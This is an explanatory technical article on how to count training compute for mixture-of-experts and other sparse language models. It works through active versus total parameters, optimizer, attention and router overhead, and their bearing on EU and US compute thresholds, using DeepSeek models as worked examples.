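# Counting training compute for mixture-of-experts and other sparse AI models

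## What is counted, and why sparse models complicate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers have long used this figure to plan budgets and compare models, and it now has legal weight too. According to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^23 operations is "general-purpose" and that one trained with more than 10^25 carries systemic risk. US state laws, such as California's, use a threshold of 10^26.

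*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons to count operations even though the concern is what a model can do. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, whereas capabilities only show up afterwards. Outsiders can check the figure, at least roughly. Compute costs money, so a threshold mainly affects the developers with the most money. The study concedes that the link between compute and capability is loose, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed for the same results.

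The usefulness of a compute threshold depends on how compute is counted. Most counts multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, which assumes that every parameter is used for every token. In a growing number of models, most parameters are not used for any given token, so the formula gives quite different results depending on whether it includes all parameters or only those used for each token.

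### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, most of which are arranged in rectangular grids called matrices. Text enters the model as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. In the forward pass, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another, layer by layer, to predict the next token. The training software then compares the prediction with the actual next token. In the backward pass, it works back through the same layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. After each batch of text, the software adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

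One FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division in these calculations. As *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, points out, people easily confuse the total number of operations with a speed, because FLOPS with a capital S (or FLOP/s) means operations per second. Laws use the total, whereas chip data sheets give the speed. The figure that Erben and colleagues use for the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100, a common training chip, is close to 10^15 operations per second. One such chip running constantly at that speed would need about three years to reach 10^23 operations and more than three hundred years to reach 10^25.

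Where does the six come from? Take a tiny matrix that turns three input numbers into two output numbers. It has six parameters. To get each output, the computer multiplies the three inputs by three parameters and adds up the products, so each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations per parameter in the forward pass. (Strictly, adding up three products takes two additions and not three. The convention ignores this, and in matrices thousands of numbers wide the difference disappears.)

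The backward pass costs twice as much because the software has to work out two things at every matrix:

- how the error depends on each parameter, since that is what tells it how to change the parameter;
- how the error depends on the numbers that came into the matrix, since those came out of the layer before, and the calculation for that layer starts from them.

Each of these is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass, and takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter, and the whole cycle takes six. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives this in full from the chain rule. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in *Scaling*, a University of Washington lecture, list the six operations for a single parameter, the last of which adds the result to those from the rest of the batch. Frozen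 parameters, which training no longer changes, provide a useful check on this reasoning. The software can skip the first item on the list above for them, so Erben and colleagues count four operations per frozen parameter instead of six.

With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for training compute, the result is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

This is the 6ND formula, whose usual source is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They stated what they left out to keep it simple. N excludes the embeddings, the table in which the model looks up the list of numbers for each incoming token, because a lookup takes almost no arithmetic. The formula also omits part of the compute for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. That comparison multiplies the tokens' numbers by one another,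 so a parameter count doesn't capture it, and the compute it takes per token grows with the length of the text.

The omission matters little when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token) is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens the model reads at a time. The European Commission (2025) repeats this test in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, but uses the number of parameters instead of the width that Kaplan and colleagues use. This looks like a mistake, because a model reading 131,000 tokens at a time would need only well over 11,000 parameters to pass, and language models have at least millions. In practice, the omission usually causes only a small error. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model from Meta, Erben and colleagues found a gap of about 6% between the short formula and a detailed count.

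Here is the formula at work on a small dense model, dense meaning that every token uses every parameter. The European Commission gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is three quarters of the 10^23 threshold. Tokens count exactly as much as parameters in this calculation, so a small model can exceed the threshold if it is trained on enough data. Another model on the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23. D counts every token processed, including repeats. One developer on the list trained on a collection of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission puts D at about 10 trillion.

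Some training runs do more arithmetic than the formula allows for. Activation recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing, repeats part of the forward pass during the backward pass so that the chips don't have to keep all the intermediate results in memory. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the total from six to eight, as in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021).

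### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block, made of two or three large matrices, processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks hold a large share of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward block in some or all layers with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small component called the router. Attention usually stays the same.

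When a token reaches such a layer, four things happen:

1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a small matrix with one column per expert. This gives each expert a score.
2. The software keeps the few highest scores, say the top two, and converts them into weights.
3. The experts with those scores process the token, each exactly as an ordinary feed-forward block would. The other experts do nothing with it.
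4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results together.

If the router settles on experts 3 and 7 with weights 0.7 and 0.3, then the output for a token x is 0.7 × E3(x) + 0.3 × E7(x). The next token in the same sentence may go to experts 1 and 4, and the next MoE layer has a router and experts of its own. Some designs add a shared expert that every token passes through whatever the router does. (The word "expert" promises too much, incidentally. There is seldom one for mathematics and another for grammar.)

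The backward pass also skips unused experts. An expert that played no part in a prediction had no effect on the error, so it needs no gradient calculation. The figure of six operations per parameter therefore applies only to the parameters used for a given token, and the figure for the rest is zero. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, use the term "FLOP-free parameters". These parameters are FLOP-free only for a single token, though. Over trillions of tokens, the router normally uses all the experts, so all of them are trained.

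### One model, two parameter counts

An MoE model's size can be counted in two ways. Its total parameters are all the learned numbers it stores. Its active parameters, in the definition Abnar and colleagues use, are those in the experts a token is sent to plus those in the rest of the network, which runs for every token.

Suppose a toy layer has a width of 1,000 and eight experts, two of which process each token. Attention needs four 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, or 4 million parameters. Each expert expands a token's vector from 1,000 numbers to 5,000 and then reduces it back to 1,000, which takes 10 million parameters. The router's matrix is 1,000 by 8.

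| Part of the layer | Parameters stored | Parameters at work on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4 million | 4 million |
| Router | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Experts | 80 million (all eight) | 20 million (two of eight) |
| Whole layer | about 84 million | about 24 million |

The toy layer uses two of its eight experts, or 25%, for each token, but 24/84 of its parameters, or about 29%, are active because attention and the router run for every token. The gap widens as attention takes up more of the model. The share of experts in use, which developers often advertise, is therefore not enough to work out the active count. Some model names do give it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active. Other names can mislead, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which suggests 56 billion parameters. That model also uses two of eight experts, and it has 47 billion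 parameters in total and 13 billion active, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

A model with fifty of these toy layers has 4.2 billion total parameters and 1.2 billion active ones, excluding embeddings. For training on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP with total parameters and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP with active parameters. The EU's 10^23 threshold falls between the two.

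The lower figure correctly describes the arithmetic, since the chips never perform the other operations. Researchers mostly agree on this. Abnar and colleagues find six times active parameters times tokens a good estimate for MoE models, and Erben and colleagues define N as the parameters active in a forward pass. The idea predates the current wave of MoE models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, tabulated the training compute of various models and included a column for the fraction of parameters active on each token. The fraction was one half for T5, because each token passes through only one of the model's two halves.

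*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses active parameters for the MoE models in its compute table but labels the column "Total parameters". Because labels can be wrong in this way, anyone checking a compute estimate should find out which parameter count N refers to before trusting the result.

### Two ways to count, and what goes in

All the calculations so far use the architecture-based approach, which estimates the number of operations from the model's design and the number of training tokens. The hardware-based approach instead multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they achieved.

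The two approaches count slightly different operations. An architecture-based count normally includes little besides matrix multiplications. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026), which counts operations in dense and MoE models, includes the attention and feed-forward matrices, the router and the final step that scores every possible next token. It leaves out smaller operations, such as normalisation (rescaling the numbers between steps), sending tokens to their experts and gathering the results. Erben and colleagues consider minor operations such as normalisation too small to matter in a parameter-based estimate, and note that a hardware-based estimate includes them by default. Activation recomputation is larger, adding up to a third to the standard six operations per parameter per token, but the European Commission does not require developers to count it.

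The Commission has been less helpful on parameters. Its guidelines give the 6ND formula for "some dense large language models" and define the parameter term as the total number of parameters. A dense model has only one parameter count. The instruction to use active parameters for MoE models comes from a study by Erben and colleagues, which carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. A developer whose model resembles the fifty-layer toy model therefore has to know which parameters go into the formula, which operations count towards the total, and who has the authority to decide.

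## Finding the parameters that work on each token

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how much depends on the choice of N. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active ones and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The 6ND formula turns these into two very different results:

- with total parameters, 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP;
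- with active parameters, 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The first figure is 18 times the second. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, so the first figure is six times the threshold and the second is a third of it.

Adding up the work expert by expert shows why the lower figure is right. An expert with P parameters performs 6P operations for each token it receives and none for the others, so over the whole run it performs 6P operations times the number of tokens it received.

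Now take all the experts in one layer together. DeepSeek-V3's router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. Some experts may be more popular than others, but the numbers of tokens they receive must add up to 8D, because each of the D tokens counts eight times. The layer's routed experts therefore perform 6 × 8P × D operations, exactly as if the layer had only eight experts and every token used them all. The other 248 give the router more to choose from and add nothing to the sum. (This assumes that every token reaches all eight of its experts. Some models drop tokens when an expert is full, but DeepSeek reports that it dropped none.)

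### The optimizer updates every parameter

The active-parameter count leaves out the work of the optimizer, a routine that uses the gradients to update all 671 billion parameters after each batch. Even an expert that received no token in that batch changes slightly, because the optimizer carries over part of its earlier updates and shrinks every parameter a little.

How much work is it? DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, a widely used optimizer that keeps two running averages for each parameter. Updating the averages takes about seven operations, and the remaining steps (corrections, a square root, a division, the shrinking) take about ten more. Assume 20 operations per parameter, to be generous. For most of the run, each batch held 15,360 sequences of about 4,096 tokens, or 63 million tokens. Spread over the batch, the update comes to

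20 × (671 × 10^9) ÷ (63 × 10^6) ≈ 213,000 operations per token

The forward and backward passes take 222 billion operations per token, so the optimizer adds about one part in a million. The run's roughly 240,000 updates took about 3 × 10^18 FLOP in total. DeepSeek began training with batches a fifth of the final size, so the optimizer's share was five times larger at first, but still negligible. AdamW would reach 1% of the total only if the batch shrank to about 6,000 tokens, or one and a half sequences.

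The optimizer takes up a larger share of the training time than of the arithmetic, so its running time is a poor guide to how many operations it performs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on the hardware behind the model, reports that the optimizer took 0.29 seconds of a 19.93-second training step. That is 1.5% of the time for a millionth of the arithmetic, probably because the optimizer performs only a few operations on each number it fetches from memory, so the chips spend most of that time moving data.

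Muon, the optimizer that succeeded AdamW in DeepSeek's models, takes much more compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Muon updates most parts of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a next-generation model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. AdamW handles each parameter separately, whereas Muon adjusts a whole matrix of proposed changes so that no direction dominates, which requires ten rounds of matrix multiplications per update.

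In each round, the software multiplies a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is the shorter side, by its transpose (2n²m operations), squares the product (2n³) and multiplies the result by the original matrix (2n²m). Since n is no larger than m, a round takes at most 6n²m operations. The matrix has n × m parameters, so that is at most 6n operations per parameter, or 60n over ten rounds. In V4-Pro's experts, the shorter side is at most 3,072, so each update requires up to about 184,000 operations per parameter, compared with about 20 for AdamW.

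If V4-Pro's batches were as large as V3's, Muon would add at most 4.7 billion operations per token, or 1.6%, to the 294 billion given by six times the active parameters. Smaller batches would raise this share in proportion. Muon's share is roughly ten thousand times AdamW's, so a careful count for a model trained with Muon should list it separately. The formula should still use active parameters, because using total parameters would make the result for V4-Pro 33 times larger instead of 1.6% larger.

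### From a published configuration to an active count

Developers usually publish the active count as one rounded number. Anyone who has the model's configuration can recalculate the count and see which parameters it includes. The configuration consists of the number of layers, the width, the attention dimensions, the number and size of the experts, and the vocabulary size.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. The first three layers have ordinary dense feed-forward blocks. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight. Every expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44.0 million parameters.

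Attention takes the most care to count because its design varies between models. The toy layer in the previous section had four square matrices. DeepSeek-V3 instead reduces a token's 7,168 numbers to two smaller sets, of 1,536 and 512, then expands them for 128 parallel units called heads. A final matrix of 16,384 by 7,168 merges the heads' results and accounts for more than half of attention's parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists exact parameter counts for each part of V3, including 187.1 million per layer for attention. Multiplying out the published dimensions gives the same figure.

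| Part | Calculation | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 61 × 187.1 million | 11.41 |
| Dense feed-forward blocks | 3 × (3 × 7,168 × 18,432) | 1.19 |
| Shared experts | 58 × 44.0 million | 2.55 |
| Chosen experts | 58 × 8 × 44.0 million | 20.43 |
| Routers | 58 × (7,168 × 256) | 0.11 |
| Output layer | 129,280 × 7,168 | 0.93 |
| Sum | | 36.62 |

The sum rounds to the published 37 billion. As a second check, counting all 256 routed experts instead of eight and adding the input embedding gives 671.0 billion, which matches the published total and confirms this reading of the configuration.

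The table also shows how shortcuts can undercount active parameters. Multiplying the 671 billion total parameters by 8/256, the fraction of routed experts used, gives 21 billion, little more than half the true active count. The estimate is low partly because attention makes up almost a third of the active parameters but less than 2% of the total. Leaving out the shared expert, which "8 of 256" does not include, lowers the count by 2.55 billion parameters, or 7%.

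People disagree about some of the smaller items:

- **Input embedding.** This lookup table has 0.93 billion parameters, and including it would raise the active count to 37.6 billion. It should stay out, because a lookup involves no multiplication.
- **Output layer.** It has the same dimensions as the input embedding but works differently. To score all 129,280 possible next tokens, the model multiplies by the whole matrix, so all 0.93 billion parameters count. In some models one table does both jobs. It then appears once in the parameter list and has to stay in, because removing it as an "embedding" would remove the output layer's work. DeepSeek-V3 keeps two separate tables.
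- **Router.** It runs for every token and belongs in the count, though in V3 it makes up only 0.3% of the active parameters.
- **Multi-token-prediction module.** This is an extra layer that DeepSeek added for training, and it needs more explanation.

Models are ordinarily trained to predict the next token. DeepSeek-V3 was also trained to predict the one after that, using an extra module with its own attention, experts and router, and a matrix that combines two inputs. Developers can discard the module after training, so a published active count may well omit it, but it processed nearly every token during training. If its layer has the same design as V3's other MoE layers, the module uses 0.69 billion parameters of its own on each token. It also runs the main model's output layer a second time, which adds the computation of another 0.93 billion parameters but no new parameters. The total is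 1.6 billion, or 4.4% of the main model's active count. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the module performed about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model.

Whether this item applies depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same arrangement as V3. For a later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek left the module out of the main training run and trained a different one afterwards, with the rest of the model frozen. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes this stage, which needs its own compute calculation and token count.

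### Adding the attention comparisons

Multiplying the active parameters by six still leaves out the operations attention uses to compare tokens with one another. DeepSeek-V3's configuration also gives the numbers needed to calculate these. For every pair of tokens, each head multiplies two lists of 192 numbers to get a score, then uses the score to weight a list of 128 numbers. At two operations per number, that makes 640 operations per head, 81,920 for the 128 heads in a layer, and about 5 million for all 61 layers. As with ordinary matrices, the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, about 10 million, so the total is about 15 million per pair.

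Each token attends only to earlier ones. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the number of earlier tokens rises from almost none for the first to more than 4,000 for the last, and averages about 2,048. At 15 million operations for each earlier token, attention takes 31 billion operations per token. Adding the 220 billion from the parameters (6 × 36.62 billion) brings the total to about 250 billion.

Zhao and colleagues publish the same figure: approximately 250 billion operations per token at a sequence length of 4,096. Their throughput measurements support it. They report 2,048 chips performing 385 trillion operations per second each and processing 272.8 billion tokens a day, which works out at 250 billion per token. Since the multi-token-prediction module would have raised the figure to about 261 billion, their count probably leaves it out. (Not every entry in their comparison is as convincing.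 For Qwen-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters, they give 394 billion operations per token, although six times 72 billion is already 432 billion.)

They also report a higher throughput, 432 trillion operations per second, for the same chips doing the same work. Some software calculates attention for the whole grid of token pairs and then discards the half in which tokens would attend to later ones. The higher figure counts the whole grid, while the lower one counts only the half that is kept. The higher figure implies 280 billion operations per token, close to the 281 billion that the calculation above gives if every token is paired with all 4,096. Anyone including attention in an estimate should state whether they counted the whole grid or half of it.

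Here is how the items add up for V3, with each row after the second adding to the one before:

| What the count includes | Operations per token (billions) | Main training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Six times total parameters | 4,026 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Six times active parameters | 220 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| + attention to earlier tokens | 250 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| + multi-token-prediction module | 261 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
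| + the unused half of the attention grid | 292 | 4.3 × 10^24 |

Activation recomputation would add another 2–3% of the count from active parameters. To save memory, DeepSeek repeated some of the attention projections (multiplying by the matrices that expand the squeezed lists) during the backward pass.

Every row except the first is well below 10^25, so these details don't change whether V3 crosses the threshold. They might for V4-Pro, because six times its active parameters times its tokens is 9.7 × 10^24, only 3% below the threshold. A multi-token-prediction module that added the same share of compute as V3's would close that gap. Muon and the attention comparisons would also raise the total, while an input embedding included in the published 49 billion would lower it. The margin is too narrow for a rounded active-parameter count to settle whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold.

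Attention also takes more compute per token as sequences get longer. After the main run, DeepSeek trained V3 in two more phases of 1,000 steps each, the first on sequences of 32,000 tokens and the second on sequences of 128,000. Each phase used about 63 billion tokens. Attention comparisons took about 246 billion operations per token in the first phase, more than all the active parameters took together, and about 980 billion in the second. The two phases used roughly 10^23 FLOP in total, nearly four times what 6ND gives for the same tokens. They added less than 3% to the total for the model because they were short, but a developer that trained on long sequences throughout would have to count attention.

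### Two published formulas for MoE models

Researchers worked out how to count operations in MoE models well before any law depended on it. Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, a study from Meta, trained dense and MoE models side by side and needed a fair way to compare their costs. They started from a formula for a dense model and added a single term for the experts:

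32 × T × l × h²

Here T is the number of training tokens, l the number of layers and h the width. A feed-forward block in these models has two matrices, one of h by 4h and one of 4h by h, so it has 8h² parameters. The study assumes full activation recomputation, which means eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so one block takes 64h² operations per token. Every second layer is an MoE layer, which sends each token to two experts where the dense model has one feed-forward block. This adds one block in half the layers, or 64h² × l/2 = 32lh² operations per token. Multiplying by T gives the term, 32Tlh².

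This calculation does not include the total number of experts. An MoE layer sends each token to two experts whether it has eight or 512. Only the router's computation grows with the number of experts, and Artetxe and colleagues ignore it because it is so small. By this method, their largest MoE model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, took 2.23 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The dense model with the same width and number of layers has 6.7 billion parameters and took 1.71 × 10^22 FLOP. The MoE model has about 160 times as many parameters but took only 30% more operations to train.

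Using these figures alongside newer estimates requires a correction for recomputation. Without recomputation, the count is six operations per parameter instead of eight, which reduces the extra term from 32Tlh² to 24Tlh².

The formula in Abnar and colleagues is more general, since it allows for any number of active experts and for experts of different sizes. They count each part of the model separately. With d for the width, n for the number of tokens the model reads at a time, V for the size of the vocabulary and E for the number of active experts, the operations per token in the forward and backward passes are:

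- attention's four matrices, 6 × 4d² per layer;
- attention's comparisons, 6 × 2nd per layer, counting the whole grid;
- the active experts, 6 × 12d² × E/G per layer;
- the router, 14d for each expert in the layer, whether active or not;
- the output layer, 6Vd, once for the whole model.

The 12d² comes from an expert with three matrices of d by 4d. G adjusts for smaller experts, so G = 2 means experts half that size. The router's factor is 14 instead of 6 because it includes directing tokens as well as scoring experts. Abnar and colleagues drop the router term from their final formula as negligible. Idle experts entered the count only through that term, so they don't affect the final result.

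To test the short formula, they divided the detailed count by six times the active parameters for models of many sizes and levels of sparsity, all with a context length of 2,048 tokens. The ratio was close to one, and closer still for larger models. This is good evidence that 6ND with active parameters works for models built like theirs, though DeepSeek-V3 is built slightly differently.

V3's experts fit the formula exactly, with G = 14, but its attention does not. The formula assumes that the heads together are as wide as the model, whereas V3's are nearly three times as wide on average, so comparing tokens takes nearly three times as many operations. If we count the whole grid of token pairs, the formula gives 247 billion operations per token for V3, while the actual dimensions give 281 billion. The formula's figure is close to DeepSeek's published 250 billion only because it counts twice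 as many token pairs as DeepSeek does but far too few operations for each, and these errors nearly cancel out.

The rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues, which compares the width with a twelfth of the sequence length, fails for the same reason. By that rule, leaving out attention comparisons should lower V3's estimate by about 5%, but it actually lowers it by 14%. A ready-made formula is fine for a first estimate, but where the configuration is public, counting from the actual matrices is more reliable and takes little longer.

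### When the active count varies from token to token

Some models use more parameters for some tokens than for others. LongCat-Flash, which the Chinese company Meituan released in 2025, includes experts that return a token unchanged. A token that the router sends to one of these takes less compute than a token that goes only to ordinary experts. The model has 560 billion parameters in total and uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of them per token, or about 27 billion on average.

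Training compute should be calculated from the average number of active parameters per token. Each token contributes six operations per active parameter, so the total is exactly six times the average count times the number of tokens, however much the individual counts vary. Using the minimum would understate LongCat-Flash's training compute by 31%, and using the maximum would overstate it by 16%. The average also has to come from the training data. A router may activate quite different numbers of parameters on users' questions than on training text, and its behavior can change during the run, so an average measured on the finished model is only a substitute. If a developer publishes only a range, the compute estimate should also be a range.

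The active parameter count of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash varies for another reason. The main network has 552 billion parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that 8 billion are active when the model reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes an answer. Most prompt tokens only need to pass through the first half of the network, because the model does not have to predict anything until the prompt ends. Each token it writes passes through both halves.

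Neither activity is training, but the 16 billion count should apply to the main training run. In that run, the model practises predicting the next token at every position in the text, and predictions come out of the second half, so every token should need both halves. With 45 trillion training tokens, the 16 billion count gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 8 billion count would give half that. DeepSeek also says that the model has a quarter of V4-Pro's activated parameters. V4-Pro has 49 billion, so a quarter is about 12 billion, midway between the two counts.

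The same model also accepts images, and the compute used by its image-processing network has to be counted separately. That network divides a picture into small patches and merges every nine patches into one token for the language model. Multiplying the network's parameters by the number of image tokens would therefore undercount its compute by a factor of nine.

### Parameters that the model only looks up

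The input embedding is a small part of most large models, so including it by mistake causes little error. Newer designs have much bigger lookup tables. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram, a component that stores information about runs of two, three or four tokens. For each run, a fixed calculation produces the addresses of the matching entries in a set of tables, and the model reads those entries.

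According to its published dimensions, Engram has two modules, and each reads 2,048 numbers for each of the three run lengths. Each token therefore uses 12,288 numbers out of 196 billion, or about one in 16 million. Reading them takes no multiplication. The backward pass adds a correction to the entries the token used. The optimizer goes through the tables once per batch, which takes negligible compute for the same reason as with AdamW.

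Some parts of such a component still require computation, however. After the lookup, the model multiplies the 12,288 numbers by ordinary matrices before combining them with the rest of its calculations. Those matrices work on every token, so they count at the usual six operations per parameter. The parameter count therefore leaves out the tables but includes the matrices that process their output.

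Treating the tables as active would count arithmetic that never took place. It would raise the active count from 16 billion to 212 billion parameters and the estimate for the main training run from 4.3 × 10^24 to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well past the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

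## Router cost and uneven load across experts

Multiplying the number of active parameters by six gives the training compute per token for the experts the token passes through. Training also involves overhead, only some of which is arithmetic: the router has to score the experts, chips have to send tokens to one another, and some experts receive far more tokens than others.

Running time is a poor guide to how much compute the router uses, as it is for the optimizer. According to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, choosing experts and rearranging the tokens for them adds about 9% to a layer's running time, even after optimization. Yet the router holds only 0.3% of DeepSeek-V3's active parameters.

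### The router's arithmetic

At six operations per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's routers take 0.64 billion of the model's 220 billion operations per token. Leaving them out would cause an error of about 0.3%, far less than the 5% that an industry forum's guidance (discussed in a later section) allows for ignoring routers.

The share grows when a model has many small experts, because the router scores every expert while each token passes through only a few. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, give a formula for the training operations that one MoE layer performs per token:

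18khs + 14Mh

Here h is the model's width, M the number of experts in the layer, k the number each token uses, and s the inner width of an expert, meaning the length of the list it works with internally. The first term is for the chosen experts, which have three matrices of h by s each, at six operations per parameter. The second is for routing. Dividing the second by the first cancels the width:

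routing ÷ experts ≈ 0.78 × M ÷ (k × s)

So routing takes relatively more computation when the number of experts is large compared with the combined inner width of the few that a token uses. For DeepSeek-V3, routing takes 0.78 × 256 ÷ (8 × 2,048), or 1.2%, as many operations as the chosen experts. The model would need about 2,100 experts of the same size in every layer for this ratio to reach 10%.

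Abnar and colleagues use the same router factor of 14. It comes from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, in which Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) count six operations for scoring and eight for moving tokens. The eight cover four movements at two operations each: tokens go to the experts, results come back, and the corresponding gradients move in both directions during the backward pass. Krajewski and colleagues say the true figure depends on the software and lies between 6 and 20.

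Some software moves tokens to their experts by matrix multiplication, which adds arithmetic that copying would not. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that multiplies each group of tokens by a grid of mostly zeros, with ones marking the destinations. This suited Google's chips, which handle large multiplications well. With two experts per token and just enough slots for an even split, the extra work of doing these multiplications in full, as a fraction of the experts' forward-pass work, is the group size divided by the expert's inner width. For groups of 1,024 tokens and an inner width of 8,192, that is an eighth. Newer software mostly copies the tokens instead, so for a current model the usual six operations per router parameter is the better figure.

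The table compares the compute used for routing with the compute used by the chosen experts, under both conventions. The model dimensions come from Wong and colleagues, who trained the small models in the last two rows for their experiments.

| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token | Inner width | Routing ÷ experts, at 6 | Routing ÷ experts, at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8 | 2 | 16,384 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
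| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 512 | 10 | 512 | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| Test model, 128 experts | 128 | 4 | 32 | 33% | 78% |
| Test model, 1,024 experts | 1,024 | 4 | 64 | 133% | 311% |

Among the large models, Qwen3-Next has the highest share of its active parameters in routers. If all 48 of its layers are MoE layers, its routers have 50 million parameters, or 1.7% of the 3 billion active ones. That is still small, and it doesn't need to be added separately if the published active count includes the routers.

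In small research models, routing can take a large share of the operations. Krajewski and colleagues trained a model with a width of only 384 and varied how finely they divided its experts. The model learned the most in a given amount of time with 512 experts per layer. With 1,024 experts of half the size, the extra routing outweighed the benefit. By their formula, routing took 21% of the operations with 512 experts and 34% with 1,024. Very large models can use more experts because their experts are wider. For the largest model they project, with 4,096 experts per layer, routing would take only about 4% of the operations by the same formula.

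The trend towards smaller experts has prompted attempts to reduce the router's compute. In *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026), Wong and colleagues replace the router's one large matrix with two thin ones to reduce the computation needed to compare each token with every expert. With a width of 512 and 8,192 experts, the ordinary router has 4.2 million parameters per layer and theirs has 0.56 million. An estimate for such a model should use the thin matrices, because multiplying width by number of experts would overstate the router's compute more than sevenfold.

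Their paper also shows how much the convention can matter. They built pairs of models, one with an ordinary router and one with more experts and the router that needs less computation, sized so that both took about the same number of operations. They then recounted the operations for using the models (not training them), leaving out all of the router's operations except its matrix multiplications. By that count, the models with that router took 4.5% to 12.5% fewer operations than the models they were paired with. The difference comes only from the counting rule, since the models and the work they did stayed the same.

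Wong and colleagues found that, with the same number and size of experts, a training step took 10% to 23% longer with the ordinary router than with the lower-compute router. But in pairs of models matched for operations, the models with the lower-compute router took 15% to 42% longer per step. These models had five to six times as many total parameters as their counterparts, and Wong and colleagues attribute the extra time to work that grows with that total, such as the optimizer's updates.

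Some arrangements also repeat the router's work. In one that Wong and colleagues tested, every chip holds the whole batch and scores all the tokens, so four chips do the same scoring four times. In the other, each chip scores only its own tokens and nothing is repeated. The standard formula counts the scoring once, as in the second arrangement. Its result would need a correction for a model that uses the first arrangement and has a compute-heavy router.

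### Traffic between chips

A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 does not fit on one chip, so developers spread its experts over many, which is called expert parallelism. A token starts on one chip, but the eight experts the router picks for it may be on eight others. Each MoE layer therefore needs two exchanges between chips in the forward pass, one to send tokens to their experts and one to return the results. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, so the forward pass needs 116 exchanges, and the backward pass needs another 116.

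Chips send each other a large volume of data when routing tokens to experts. If 64 chips share the experts and each starts with 4,096 tokens, NVIDIA's formula multiplies those tokens by the eight experts each one needs, then subtracts the 1/64 of copies that stay on the same chip. That leaves each chip with 32,256 copies to send, each a list of 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, each chip sends about 460 megabytes in one exchange of one layer.

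Hardly any of this is arithmetic. When the experts' results return, the layer multiplies each one by its weight and adds them up. This takes about 115,000 operations per token, compared with 705 million for the eight experts in the same forward pass.

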